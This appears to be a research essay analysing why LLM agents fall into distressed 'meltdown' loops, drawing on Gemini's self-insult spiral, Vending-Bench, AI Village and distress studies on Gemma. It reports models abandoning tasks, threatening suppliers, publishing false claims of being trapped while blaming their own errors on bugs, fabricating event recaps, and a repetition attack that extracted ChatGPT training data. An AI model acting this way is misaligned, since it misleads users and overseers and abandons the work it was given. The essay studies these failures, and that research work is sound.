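None of the known serving faults would explain the distress language. A fault can change which of the model's likely words appear, but "I am a disgrace" still has to be likely under the model. The June resignation letter is especially hard to attribute to a server fault because it was coherent throughout and didn't loop. Gemma 3 also produced distress language when researchers kept rejecting its answers, and anyone can run that model without Google's servers.

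The most plausible reading is therefore that Gemini had a tendency to loop and Google had no effective check to stop it. On that reading, Kilpatrick's reply fits the claim that repetition kept the spiral going, but has no bearing on how the spiral started. A fault in the serving software is still possible, especially for the 86 repeated sentences.

### Replaying the session on a reference implementation

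Google could test for a serving fault by giving the same context to a reference implementation, a simpler version of the software that its engineers trust, and seeing whether the model spirals again. A single rerun would prove little, because models don't always repeat their answers even at a temperature of zero. In an experiment from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one prompt produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs at that setting. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing at the same time.

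Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get around this by checking the original output token by token. Many servers draw a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. If token $i$ has score $u_i$ and noise $g_i$, the choice is the token with the largest

$$u_i + T g_i$$

With noise from a suitable distribution, this gives the same probabilities as the softmax at temperature $T$. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. Someone who has the seed can therefore work out which token the reference implementation would have chosen at each position. If that token is $r$ and the server actually wrote $s$, the discrepancy is

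$$\delta = (u_r + T g_r) - (u_s + T g_s)$$

which is zero when the two agree. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the reference gives "parser" a score of 3.0 and noise of 0.2, and "disgrace" a score of 1.0 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 3.2 and 1.9, so the reference would have written "parser". If the server wrote "disgrace", $\delta$ is 1.3. Rounding errors mostly cause small discrepancies, so a series of large ones would point to a fault or to different settings.

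In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched the reference exactly when the server worked properly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a normal model from one quantised to 4 bits per weight. It also detected wrong temperature settings and simulated bugs. The check takes fairly little computing time, because the reference can process a finished text in parallel instead of generating it one token at a time.

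The test should cover the comments before the July loop, especially the first self-insult, and the point where the list of disgraces turned into a repeated sentence. The loop's own tokens, about 430 of them, are the wrong ones to test because once a loop is established, the next token is so probable that a faulty server and a sound one would nearly always produce the same one. If the reference would have produced nearly the same tokens as the original in the earlier passages, the spiral came from the model and its context. If it would have produced calmer text, the serving stack is the most likely cause.

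Engineers could then find the faulty part by comparing the two systems' internal values. Gu and colleagues do this with an error ratio:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

$X_T$ is the output of one part of the suspect system, $X_R$ is the reference's output at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is the reference's output at full precision. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means the suspect system's error is about as large as ordinary rounding error. Across the faults studied, the ratio almost always stayed below 1.5 for sound parts and ranged from about 3 to over 1,000 for faulty ones.

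A replay can still miss a fault that changed the context before the model read it. If a harness had deleted half of Gemini's history, the reference would receive the same damaged history and might well produce the same spiral. Engineers would also have to compare the saved context with what the harness should have sent.

Only Google can run this test on Gemini, because the model's weights are not public. Outside researchers could run it on Gemma 3. Besides the attention fault, Gu and colleagues found that vLLM had omitted the token that marks the start of Gemma 3's input, which made the model worse at mathematics. A study that provokes distress in Gemma with impossible puzzles should therefore confirm that the software isn't making the model fail more often or loop more easily.

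## Escalation or steady cycling: what each would show

Gemini's comments in the July session got gloomier over time, and this looks like an obvious problem for the degeneration account. A stuck record doesn't get worse. As an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A pure repetition loop settles into a cycle. From then on it adds nothing new, and the model becomes almost certain of each token.
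2. Some meltdown spirals intensify and add new content.
3. Those spirals are therefore not pure repetition loops.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether both are true. If $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, a cycle means that there is a fixed length $n$ such that, from some point on,

$$w_t = w_{t+n}$$

For the last line of the July session, $n$ is about five tokens. A cycle is inevitable in one idealised case, a greedy decoder that reads only the last $k$ tokens. It always picks the same next token after the same $k$ tokens. There are finitely many strings of $k$ tokens, so one must eventually recur, and the output then cycles forever. Reaching that point can take a very long time, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion strings of just two tokens. An agent also keeps receiving new text from its harness, which can break a cycle.

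The first premise holds for verbatim loops, but degenerate text also includes patterned text, in which one part of a fixed frame keeps changing. In the Gemma 4 list of constellations that got stuck on Volans, every line had a higher number, but the model made no progress. Intensifying is therefore different from adding content, although the second premise equates them.

### The "disgrace" transcript in order

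The early comments in the July session don't follow a fixed pattern. According to PC Gamer, Gemini called itself a fool for missing an error in a macro, and four attempts later called the session a marathon. It then announced "the moment of truth", immediately wrote "I am defeated", and went back to work. Over the next twenty or so attempts it called itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". These remarks share little wording. The optimism before the "moment of truth" is hard to explain if the despair came only from earlier despair, and easier if the tone changed with events.

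In the final report, according to the text that Business Insider quotes, Gemini sensibly planned to take a break and return with "a fresh pair of eyes". It then apologised, called itself a failure and began the list of disgraces.

Deccan Herald's *'I am a disgrace...'* prints fourteen sentences that begin "I am a disgrace to", followed by the start of the verbatim loop. In the table below, a word is new if it has not appeared since "I am a failure", the sentence just before the first of these.

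| What Gemini was a disgrace to | Sentences | Words | New words | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession, family, species, planet | 4 | 28 | 8 | 29% |
| This universe, then all universes, then possible and impossible ones | 4 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| Everything that exists, has existed or does not exist, in four versions | 4 | 67 | 8 | 12% |
| "Everything", then "nothing" | 2 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| No object: "I am a disgrace." | 86 | 344 | 0 | 0% |

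After the first sentence of the list, every new word is in the slot. The slot also grows predictably. Species, planet and universe are a familiar series from small to large. Gemini then mostly copied its previous sentence and inserted a few words, going from "all universes" to "all possible universes" to "all possible and impossible universes". The sentences are almost in order of length. Among the first twelve, 50 pairs differ in length, and the longer sentence comes later in 48 of them.

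To write such a list, a model only has to repeat a sentence frame and fill its slot with something bigger each time, which is not much harder than counting. The series runs out at "everything", since no term is larger. Gemini then wrote "nothing" and after that dropped the slot, much as the models Ivgi and colleagues studied fell back on exact repetition. The list therefore fits the degeneration account even though it escalates.

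To test whether the pattern itself produces the escalation, researchers could give an open model the list in reverse, from all universes down to the planet and the species. If the model continues with something smaller, such as a family, it is extending the series in whichever direction the series runs. If it returns to something larger, the escalation has another source.

### Four vending machines and a misunderstood delivery

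Some spirals change much more than the words in one slot of a repeated template. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and sent a sub-agent to fill the machine. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, and a run lasted up to 2,000 messages. Breakdowns usually began with a misunderstanding about a delivery. Typically, the agent assumed its goods had arrived, tried to restock too early and got an error. It could have fixed this by waiting for the delivery email.

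In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced a "critical system failure" and declared the business closed. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, so Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. These steps would make no sense in a different order, because the fee only looks like theft if Sonnet has already declared the business closed.

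Sonnet then refused to continue, and the harness kept sending it the same reminder to carry on with its mission. Its replies became more like the disgrace list, with a higher authority each time. One was an entry in a federal crime database, a later one cited the laws of physics and called the business "METAPHYSICALLY IMPOSSIBLE", and another was a note announcing complete silence. The database entry listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack", which add up to the original $500, so Sonnet was still using some facts from the simulation. In the published excerpts, though, the story mostly stops developing when the simulation stops supplying new events.

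Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on a template for longer. It checked its inventory only once, before the goods arrived, then accused the supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. Later it drafted a "TOTAL NUCLEAR LEGAL INTERVENTION", then another version with "quantum" and "beyond infinity" inserted almost everywhere. A few facts did change, with the timeline growing from 77 to 124 days and the damages rising from $30,926.50 to $54,520.50.

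Haiku's memory filled up after 32 days on average, so by day 77 its mild early emails had probably dropped out of the context, leaving only recent threats, each harsher than the one before. A model that continues the trend in its context would keep escalating, even without any record of how the dispute began.

OpenAI's o3-mini made the same kind of mistake about a delivery but fell into a calm loop. It started typing out its tool calls instead of making them, and repeated a line about advancing the simulation to the next day. It failed to make a working call for about 1,300 messages, including the harness's reminders. Since o3-mini stayed calm after a similar misunderstanding, the misunderstanding alone can't explain Sonnet's distress.

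Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from its spiral. It wrote that the business had failed, and about 700 messages later it was writing pleas for something to do and complaints of "existential dread". It then began to narrate its situation as a story about a listless agent checking its inbox. In the story, the agent noticed from the date on an email that the goods had arrived after its attempt to restock. Gemini then had the machine restocked and made some sales. A verbatim loop would not have introduced the date, so at least the end of this spiral was not pure repetition.

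Backlund and Petersson also tested whether full context windows could explain the agents' decline. For nine models, they compared the average day on which the context window filled with the average day on which sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. The correlation across the models was only 0.167. With nine data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The large gaps for individual models are more informative, because if a full window were the trigger, sales should have stopped around the time it filled. Sales can also stop without a meltdown, as they did for o3-mini.

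### A message in a bottle

In the AI Village, an experiment run by the organisation AI Digest, several models share a chat and pursue goals for days or weeks, each with a computer and internet access. In the summer of 2025 they competed to run the most profitable merchandise store. According to Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, Gemini 2.5 Pro published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on the publishing site Telegraph on 9 July. Carrigan quotes a longer version in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*. Gemini blamed "catastrophic system failures", noted that its competitors were pulling ahead, explained why it couldn't contact the administrators and asked for human help.

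The message has some repetition, such as several references to being stuck, but it also has a cause, a consequence and a request, so no cycle or single template could produce it. Most of its claims were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the contest's official account, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, with corrections from human editors. The editors explain that most of the "bugs" were the model's own mistakes, such as misclicks, and that it had emailed the help desk and ignored the reply. Its store had already been open for about a week when it published the message.

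Gemini's tone changed once its terminal worked again. In a chat that Carrigan reproduces, a helper asked how it was feeling, and it wrote that it was "incredibly relieved" but anxious about the lost time. The question invited an emotional answer, so this is only weak evidence that the earlier distress depended on the technical problems.

The story in a spiral can also keep changing without the distress intensifying. *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) describes a chess tournament in the AI Village during which Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that its computer was broken. It called the administrators' advice "deeply disappointing", quit the tournament and appointed itself village historian. By the time it was writing smugly about the other agents' problems, its distress had eased.

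The table sorts the cases by whether they intensify and whether they add content. Only the cases in the last column are evidence against a pure loop.

| | Little new content | New content |
|---|---|---|
| **Intensity level or falling** | The 86 repeated sentences; o3-mini's calm line | Gemini as chess historian |
| **Intensity rising** | The list of disgraces; Haiku's later threats | Sonnet's path from closing the business to contacting the FBI |

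In one case, repetition seems to have come before despair. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, report that Gemini kept repeating the same message in the Village chat and couldn't stop. It then wrote that its "compulsion" could turn its attempts at self-correction into the failure itself. This gives some support to the claim that repetition sets off the spiral, but the mechanism is unexpected. The loop gave the model another failure to write about, so it did not have to copy its despair from the repeated message.

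Repetition and plot can also occur together. By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent weeks claiming that a "hostile adversary" was sabotaging its computer, and it kept repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken". According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), other agents urged it to run two simple network checks. Both succeeded, and Gemini retracted its theory the same day. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, although AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes the retraction as short-lived. Repetition may have helped sustain the theory for weeks, but new evidence could still interrupt it.

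New content counts against a repetition loop, but it doesn't show that the model understood its situation or felt anything, because a plot that is new to the context may still come from the training text. Pleas from trapped machines are common in fiction, and Carrigan suggests that Gemini's message may simply follow a developing trope.

### Four measures

Readers who judge transcripts by eye can easily find a plot or a loop where they expect one. Four measures would make the comparison more objective.

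The simplest is novelty per sentence. If $W_k$ is the set of different words in sentence $k$, its novelty is

$$N_k = \frac{\lvert W_k \setminus (W_1 \cup \dots \cup W_{k-1}) \rvert}{\lvert W_k \rvert}$$

Novelty is the share of a sentence's words that no earlier sentence contains. It falls in any long text as the common words get used up, so researchers would have to compare a spiral with a calm session of the same length. They should also count new facts, because a model can keep introducing synonyms while repeating the same content.

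Entropy would show where in a sentence the next token is still uncertain. Suppose a template sentence has seven tokens, six of them certain and one with eight equally likely options. Entropy is 3 bits at the uncertain token and zero at the others, an average of about 0.43 bits per token. Ordinary comments have uncertain tokens in many places. Measuring entropy requires the model's probabilities, so outside researchers would need an open model.

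For the third measure, raters would score the intensity of each sentence without knowing its position, because raters who read the transcript in order might expect things to get worse and score later sentences higher. Researchers would then plot the scores against position and against the results of the agent's tests to see which one intensity follows.

The fourth measure is whether readers can tell the original from a copy with its sentences shuffled. If 15 of 20 readers chose correctly, guessing alone would produce a result at least that good only about 2 percent of the time. But the disgrace list would pass this test easily, because its order is obvious. Researchers should therefore also sort the shuffled sentences by length or by rated intensity. If a simple sort restores the order as well as readers can, the order reflects a rising scale rather than a plot.

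| Measure | Verbatim loop | Template with a changing slot | Fresh response to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Zero after the first cycle | Low, and confined to the slot | Similar to a calm session, with new facts |
| Entropy | Near zero everywhere | Near zero except at the slot | Uncertain tokens throughout |
| Intensity by position | Flat | Flat or steadily rising, whatever happens in the task | Rises after failures and falls after good news |
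| Shuffled order | Nobody can notice | Unnoticeable, or a simple sort restores it | Readers notice because causes must precede effects |

Degeneration could explain the loop and the template, but not a spiral that keeps responding to events. A single session can include all three, so researchers should apply the measures to short stretches instead of averaging over the transcript. Judging by the published extracts, the July session started as a response to events, became a template in the final report and ended as a verbatim loop.

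### Which transcripts get published

The published cases can show that a type of spiral exists, but not how common it is. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini Reportedly Exhibits Repetitive Self-Deprecating Responses Attributed to Bug* lists three reports for the 2025 cases, all news articles about social media posts. People are more likely to post a transcript that ends with the model calling itself a disgrace to all possible universes than one where it repeats the same apology 50 times. If only one spiral in ten escalated, but users were 50 times as likely to post an escalating spiral as a steady one, about 85 percent of the posted spirals would escalate.

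Quotation distorts the record further. Journalists pick the most colourful lines, which makes a session look more varied than it was. Engadget and Business Insider print different sentences directly before Gemini's "I am sorry for the trouble", so either the apology occurred twice or one outlet cut the text without marking it. Research papers can have similar problems. Backlund and Petersson chose Haiku's excerpts because they were especially clear and worrying. They also number the same email 1,460 in one table and 1,081 in another, a discrepancy that affects any measure based on position.

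Some quotations may not be the model's own words. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that the visible reasoning of the Gemini models in the Village came from a separate model that summarised the original. A summary would probably replace repeated sentences with varied ones, so a verbatim loop could look like a developing story. The Telegraph message doesn't have this problem, because Gemini published it directly.

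A less selective source is AI Village's release of more than 1,427 hours of Gemini 2.5 Pro data on Hugging Face, which includes uneventful sessions that nobody would post. Researchers would need to work from the original logs, because summaries written by models can be wrong. In a summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Gemini never listed a product, although Gemini's store received four orders. The LessWrong version of *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* reports that when staff asked four agents to recap an event they had organised, three made up much of their accounts.

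Sampling individual messages at random would not work well either, because a single message can't show whether a spiral is escalating. The sample would also contain few of the repeated messages. AI Digest counts 43,181 messages from Gemini 2.5 Pro, of which hundreds were near-identical announcements that it would wait, and even 900 of those would be only about 2 percent of the total. Researchers should instead pick whole days at random and apply the four measures to every stretch in which the agent is stuck, including the calm ones.

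## Whether the emotional content is incidental

The content claim is that the emotional words in a meltdown spiral are incidental, which can mean three things. One is that any other words could have been repeated just as easily. Another is that the words have no effect, so a spiral of neutral sentences would have lasted as long and disrupted the task as much. The last is that the model feels nothing while writing them. Experiments on a model's text and internal activity can test the first two, but they can't settle whether a model feels anything, and the degeneration account doesn't depend on the answer.

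A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, training might make "I am a failure" far more likely than any neutral sentence, yet the sentence might have no effect beyond what "I'll submit" would have had.

### Rejecting every answer

The best evidence comes from *Gemma Needs Help*, in which Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders gave nine models tasks and then told them, turn after turn, that their answers were wrong. Many of the tasks were impossible number puzzles. In one, the model had to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without any step that produced 150, and the researchers falsely told it that a solution existed. Other tasks were simple questions, such as the capital of France, or requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. Most of the rejections were neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), but some were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic.

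The researchers sampled 4,000 responses per model at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature can't explain what they found. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each response from 0 to 10 by its most negative emotional expression. Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 in the eight-turn conversations, and more than 70 percent of its conversations reached 5, the threshold for high frustration. Across all conditions, 35 percent of its responses reached 5. Gemini models also scored high, though they stayed more coherent. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro called its own performance "abysmal". In the Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo families, fewer than 1 percent of responses reached 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's most negative expressions were roughly at the level of "ugh" and "argh".

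The pattern also appears outside Google's models. In an earlier version of the test, 20 percent of responses from Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, reached the threshold by the fifth turn, compared with 34 percent for Gemma. Still, all of these models were failing at similar tasks under similar pressure, and only some of them wrote about it in distressed language, which is hard to explain if the words are arbitrary.

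In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the rejections with messages such as "Continue" and "Okay". Gemma's average score on the impossible puzzles then stayed at about 1.7. The model was just as stuck and its history still filled with failed attempts, so failure and similar text were not enough to produce distress without someone telling the model it was wrong. A compiler error might have the same effect as a rejection, which would make the July session a similar case, but the experiment used only messages from a user.

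### What the frustration scale counts

The scale is confounded because it partly measures repetition. The judge's instructions illustrate a score of 9 or 10 with "i am going insane" written four times in a row, and the paper describes the top of the scale as a complete incoherent breakdown. The judge also counted verbatim loops as extreme emotion. According to the online version of *Gemma Needs Help*, one response that scored 9 contained more than 100 repetitions of a sad-face emoticon, and another that scored 10 ended with 32 crying emojis.

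The researchers had a second model, GPT-5-mini, rescore 260 responses, and 78 percent of its ratings were within a point of the originals. But both judges used the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't remove the confound.

Repetition can't explain the whole result, because Gemini models scored 6 and 7 with grammatical apologies that didn't loop. It could still explain part of Gemma's average. Collapsing every run of repeated text into a single copy before scoring would show how much.

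The blog post *Model Drama*, drafted with AI assistance, makes a different complaint, that the scale treats sensible objections as distress. Grok 4.1 scored 6 for a reply that accused the user of trying to manipulate it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4 for pointing out that calling it incorrect wouldn't change its answer. The criticism is fair, but if the judge overrated the other families' distress, the real gap between them and Gemma is wider than the gap in their scores.

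### Before and after post-training

To find the source of Gemma's tendency toward distress, Soligo and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. Base models, which have had only pretraining, don't reliably answer chat messages, so the researchers gave each model the beginning of a reply to continue. They took 20 conversations in which Gemma had become distressed and had Claude paraphrase the last reply in each to remove Gemma's style. They cut every reply at the first emotional phrase and, separately, cut the puzzle replies after 20 tokens. Base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

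The base models behaved much alike, and none averaged above 1.5 on the puzzles. Post-training raised Gemma's scores and lowered those of Qwen and OLMo. The post-trained Gemma reached the threshold in 6 percent of continuations (about 30 of 500) from openings that stopped after 20 tokens, and the base Gemma did in 2 percent (about 10 of 500). The post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. Those openings came from only ten conversations, so one or two conversations could account for much of the difference between the two Gemma models.

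Gemma's post-training may have made an existing way of writing more likely, rather than creating the distress from nothing. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that a base Gemma model already represents emotions internally in much the same way as Claude. The two main dimensions of its emotion representations account for 26.7 and 13.4 percent of their variation, compared with about 27 and 14 percent in Claude.

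Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measured how close to the surface this way of writing is. They trained Gemma 3 27B on 450 distressed replies, but let only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights change. If $e(p)$ is the model's distress score after this training, the measure is

$$R(p) = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

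or the share of the full effect that the limited training achieves. A model that is already inclined towards distress should need few weights to get $R$ close to 1. Gemma needed 15 to 25 percent of them. Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 were still well short of their full effect at 25 percent.

The researchers also trained Gemma to answer in Greek and to mention birds in nearly every sentence. It needed at least 25 percent of the weights to learn either habit. Distress needed only 5 percent in that comparison but 15 to 25 percent in the other, so the exact share is uncertain. In both comparisons, though, Gemma took up distress more readily than Greek or birds, which is the most direct evidence that other words would not have worked equally well. But Kane and colleagues tested ordinary replies, and content might matter less in a loop.

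### Training the distress away

If the wording were only a by-product of repetition, the obvious way to get rid of it would be to reduce repetition. Soligo and colleagues trained on tone instead. They used 280 pairs of replies to the same kinds of puzzle, one calm and one frustrated, and direct preference optimisation, a method with the same loss as DeLoop. The share of responses that reached the threshold fell from 35 to 0.3 percent. Scores also fell on questions unlike the puzzles, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. (Training on 650 calm replies without frustrated counterparts didn't help. One version even raised the scores slightly, perhaps because it made replies longer and gave the model more room for emotional remarks.)

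The calm replies in the published pairs still apologise and repeat the same calculations. The training therefore taught the model to prefer a different tone, but didn't specifically target repetition. The researchers didn't measure how often the model looped before and after, so repetition may have fallen as a side effect.

Shah's follow-up, *Gemma Gets Help*, makes the separation clearer. It extended the rejections to 20 turns, by which point Gemma 3's average score on mathematics puzzles was 8.0. The system prompt also offered Gemma a command to delete itself if it got too frustrated, and Gemma used it in 49 percent of the mathematics conversations. Because the prompt links frustration to deletion, this figure doesn't show that distress would lead to deletion unprompted. But when the user accepted the answers, Gemma almost never used the command.

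Shah then took 1,868 frustrated replies and trained the model to give calm ones in the same contexts. Most of the calm replies were the model's own answers to the same questions when no one had rejected them. After the training, no response at turn 20 reached the threshold, and Gemma never deleted itself in the mathematics conversations. In one of these, after a user had rejected its answer to a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball 13 times, the trained model worked out again that the ball costs five cents. A model that learned perfectly from this training would give much the same answer on every turn, so the training removed the distress while, if anything, encouraging repetition.

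*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports a smaller success with a similar approach. The training data were 6,000 of the model's own correct solutions, retold in a calm tone, and 1,500 examples of the model finding and fixing a planted mistake. Training on them reduced the rise in frustration by 1.8 points.

### Signs of distress before the words

Training on tone could stop the model from writing distressed words without removing the distress inside it. In one of two tests for this, Soligo and colleagues repeated the training while changing only some of Gemma's 62 layers. Changing only layers 40 and above had little effect, while changing only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as changing them all. They argue that changing the last few layers could have been enough to filter the wording, so the training must have altered something earlier.

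The researchers also measured emotion inside the network by converting the activity at each layer into scores for vocabulary tokens and averaging the scores of tokens for an emotion such as sadness or anger. Gemma's scores for negative emotions were raised in the middle layers 20 to 40 tokens before it first expressed an emotion. They peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal, while the trained model's scores peaked at about 0.5 when it read the same conversations.

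Copying can't easily explain a rise that comes before the first emotional phrase, since the conversation doesn't yet contain one to copy. But the method measures how strongly the model leans towards emotional words, so it may have detected only that the model was about to write one. It doesn't show that the internal activity has any other effect.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* tested this more directly. Rejection made a model break rules more often, so the researchers tried to cause the same misbehaviour by pushing the model's internal activity towards desperation. Misbehaviour instead fell slightly, by 0.040, and a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it by 0.042. The pushes were small, so this is only weak evidence that desperation doesn't cause the misbehaviour.

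### What the model's own words do

Emotional words in the context could also influence what the model writes next. Soligo and colleagues tested something close to this by hiding Gemma's earlier replies from it while keeping the user's rejections. On the impossible puzzles, its average score still rose, but only from 1.7 to 3.4. By the fifth turn, about 14 percent of responses reached the threshold, compared with about 80 percent when Gemma could see its replies. Rejection alone is therefore enough to cause some distress, and the model's own text makes it much worse.

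This supports the persistence claim in a case where the wording varies. But hiding whole replies removes both the failed calculations and the emotional remarks, and either could have been responsible. Shah's version separates them. Once a conversation's frustration score had reached at least 6, Shah rewrote all of Gemma's replies in calm language, kept their factual content, and continued to reject its answers. The score returned to 5 or more within five to seven turns.

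Shah concludes that the situation regenerates the frustration, which isn't stored in the history. That seems right about the source of the frustration, but the delay before it returned matters too. If the emotional wording had no effect, the next reply after rewriting it should have been about as frustrated as the last. The two experiments are consistent if rejection keeps causing new distress and the distress already in the context amplifies it.

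How much the earlier replies matter depends on the model. Dhoot and Shah (2026), in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, tried to provoke Gemma 4 in the same way. Its frustration scores rose with each rejection but stayed far below Gemma 3's, and it never deleted itself. They then replaced its first six replies with frustrated ones. Gemma 3 stayed equally frustrated after this treatment, but Gemma 4's scores dropped sharply in its next replies. Dhoot and Shah don't know what Google changed between the two versions. Models can sometimes detect edits to their replies, and Gemma 4 may be better at this, which could complicate the comparison.

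A calmer model isn't always better at recovering from distress. Soligo and colleagues took extremely distressed replies, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, and had a Gemma 3 model trained to be calmer continue them. The continuation still reached the threshold in 38 percent of cases. That was lower than for the original Gemma 3, but about the same as for the base model, which had no calming training.

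### Models that loop without distress

Comparisons between models offer another test. The chance of a loop in distress language is

$$P(\text{distress loop}) = P(\text{loop}) \times P(\text{distress language} \mid \text{loop})$$

If the wording were a matter of chance, the last factor would be about the same for every model, and the models that loop most would also produce the most distress. LoopBench, the problem set that Duan and colleagues designed to cause loops, gives an estimate of how often models loop. Only three models have results from both LoopBench and full conversations in *Gemma Needs Help*. A fourth, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is in both studies, but Soligo and colleagues only had it continue prepared openings. The loop rates for the two open models in the table were measured at a temperature of 1, and those for Gemini 2.5 Pro at its default settings with thinking mode off.

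| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops | Distress under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.7% | 21.4% | Low in open-ended conversations |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9% | 18.0% | Under 1% of responses reach the threshold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 7.4% | Often harshly self-critical |

Qwen3-32B looped about two and a half times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but showed much less distress. Duan and colleagues ran the open models with a mild repetition penalty, which should have made them loop less. Looping and distress therefore appear to be separate tendencies.

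The comparison is weaker than it looks, however. Only statement loops resemble "I am a disgrace", and Qwen3-32B's 0.9 percent is just six problems out of 700. Nearly all of the difference comes from repeated digits, some of which may be correct answers. Soligo and colleagues also turned off reasoning where they could, while LoopBench tested the two open models as reasoning models. LoopBench included Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, which showed the most distress, and Claude Opus 4.1 rather than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 used in the distress study.

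Above all, the tasks differ. A model that gets stuck on the digits of a square root might not get stuck when a user keeps rejecting its answers, and Gemini's users have reported many loops that long arithmetic wouldn't reveal. Comparing results within the Gemma 4 family avoids some of these problems, though the tasks still differ. Lazaridis and colleagues found that Gemma 4 models loop when asked for long factual lists, while Dhoot and Shah could hardly get Gemma 4 to express frustration by rejecting its answers.

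A better test would be to count loops in the rejection conversations. If Qwen3-32B repeats itself there as much as Gemma 3 but its replies stay calm, repetition can't be what produces the distress. If only Gemma 3 repeats itself, the degeneration account would look much stronger.

### Repeating a word on command

If repetition itself made models emotional, forcing a model to repeat a neutral word should eventually produce distress. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried forced repetition for other reasons in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then produced other text, which was mostly nonsense but included exact copies of training data. With $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 such copied passages, including contact details,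 code, research abstracts and lists of countries.

The repeated word influenced the output. The words "book" and "poem" led to passages from novels and to complete poems, and sexual words led to explicit material. A loop's content can therefore affect what the model writes after leaving it. By the same logic, a model that leaves a loop of self-insults might be more likely to write something bleak than a fix for the compiler.

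*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why the divergence happens. Models use the first token of a text as an attention sink. An early layer recognises the first token by its having no earlier tokens to attend to. In a long run of identical tokens, each copy gets the same information from earlier copies as from itself, so the later copies also look like first tokens. The paper proves that, as the run grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches that of the same token standing alone. The instructions before the run lose their influence, and the model behaves as if it were beginning a new document.

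In the examples, the text after the repetition is strange but not distressed. One LLaMA model drifted from "poem" to "poetry", "rhymes" and finally "rhyming". Another output turned into a bland passage about industrialisation in the United States, which then began repeating itself. Adjusting a single neuron in LLaMA-2 prevented the divergence.

This mechanism probably played no part in the July session. The four models that Yona and colleagues examined needed between 450 and 4,000 copies of a token, whereas Gemini repeated a whole sentence 86 times. The distress also came before the loop. Neither team was looking for emotional text. Nasr and colleagues' list of topics covers only passages they could match to the web, so it could have missed distressed text among the nonsense. Most of the models were also older than the ones known for meltdowns. Forcing Gemma 3 to repeat a neutral sentence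 and then scoring what it writes next would be a much better test.

### Probable words and what loops do with them

A defender of the degeneration account can accept nearly all of this evidence. On this view, post-training determines which words are probable after a failure, and looping then repeats them. Suppose that two models each loop in 5 percent of failing sessions, and that the repeated text is self-criticism in 40 percent of the first model's loops and 1 percent of the second's. Distress loops will then occur in 2 percent of the first model's failing sessions and 0.05 percent of the second's, a fortyfold difference, even though self-criticism is no more prone to looping than other text.

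This reply explains why model families differ and why training on tone works. It fits the experiment with "Continue" and "Okay", because without rejections Gemma wrote little self-criticism for a loop to amplify. It also fits the finding that random strings of tokens reinforce themselves. But it requires dropping the onset claim, since the distress now begins with a learned response to rejection, and the idea that any words could have filled the loop. The only idea left is that the words have no effect once they are in the loop.

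Gemma 4 is a problem even for that reduced version. Dhoot and Shah gave it six frustrated replies to build on, and the frustration faded instead of growing. Gemma 4 can get stuck in verbatim loops, so the tendency to repeat text must be at least partly separate from the tendency to sustain a tone. The defender could answer that replies written by someone else were improbable for Gemma 4, and that improbable text reinforces itself less. Without the probabilities Gemma 4 assigned to those replies, we can't tell whether that explains the whole drop.

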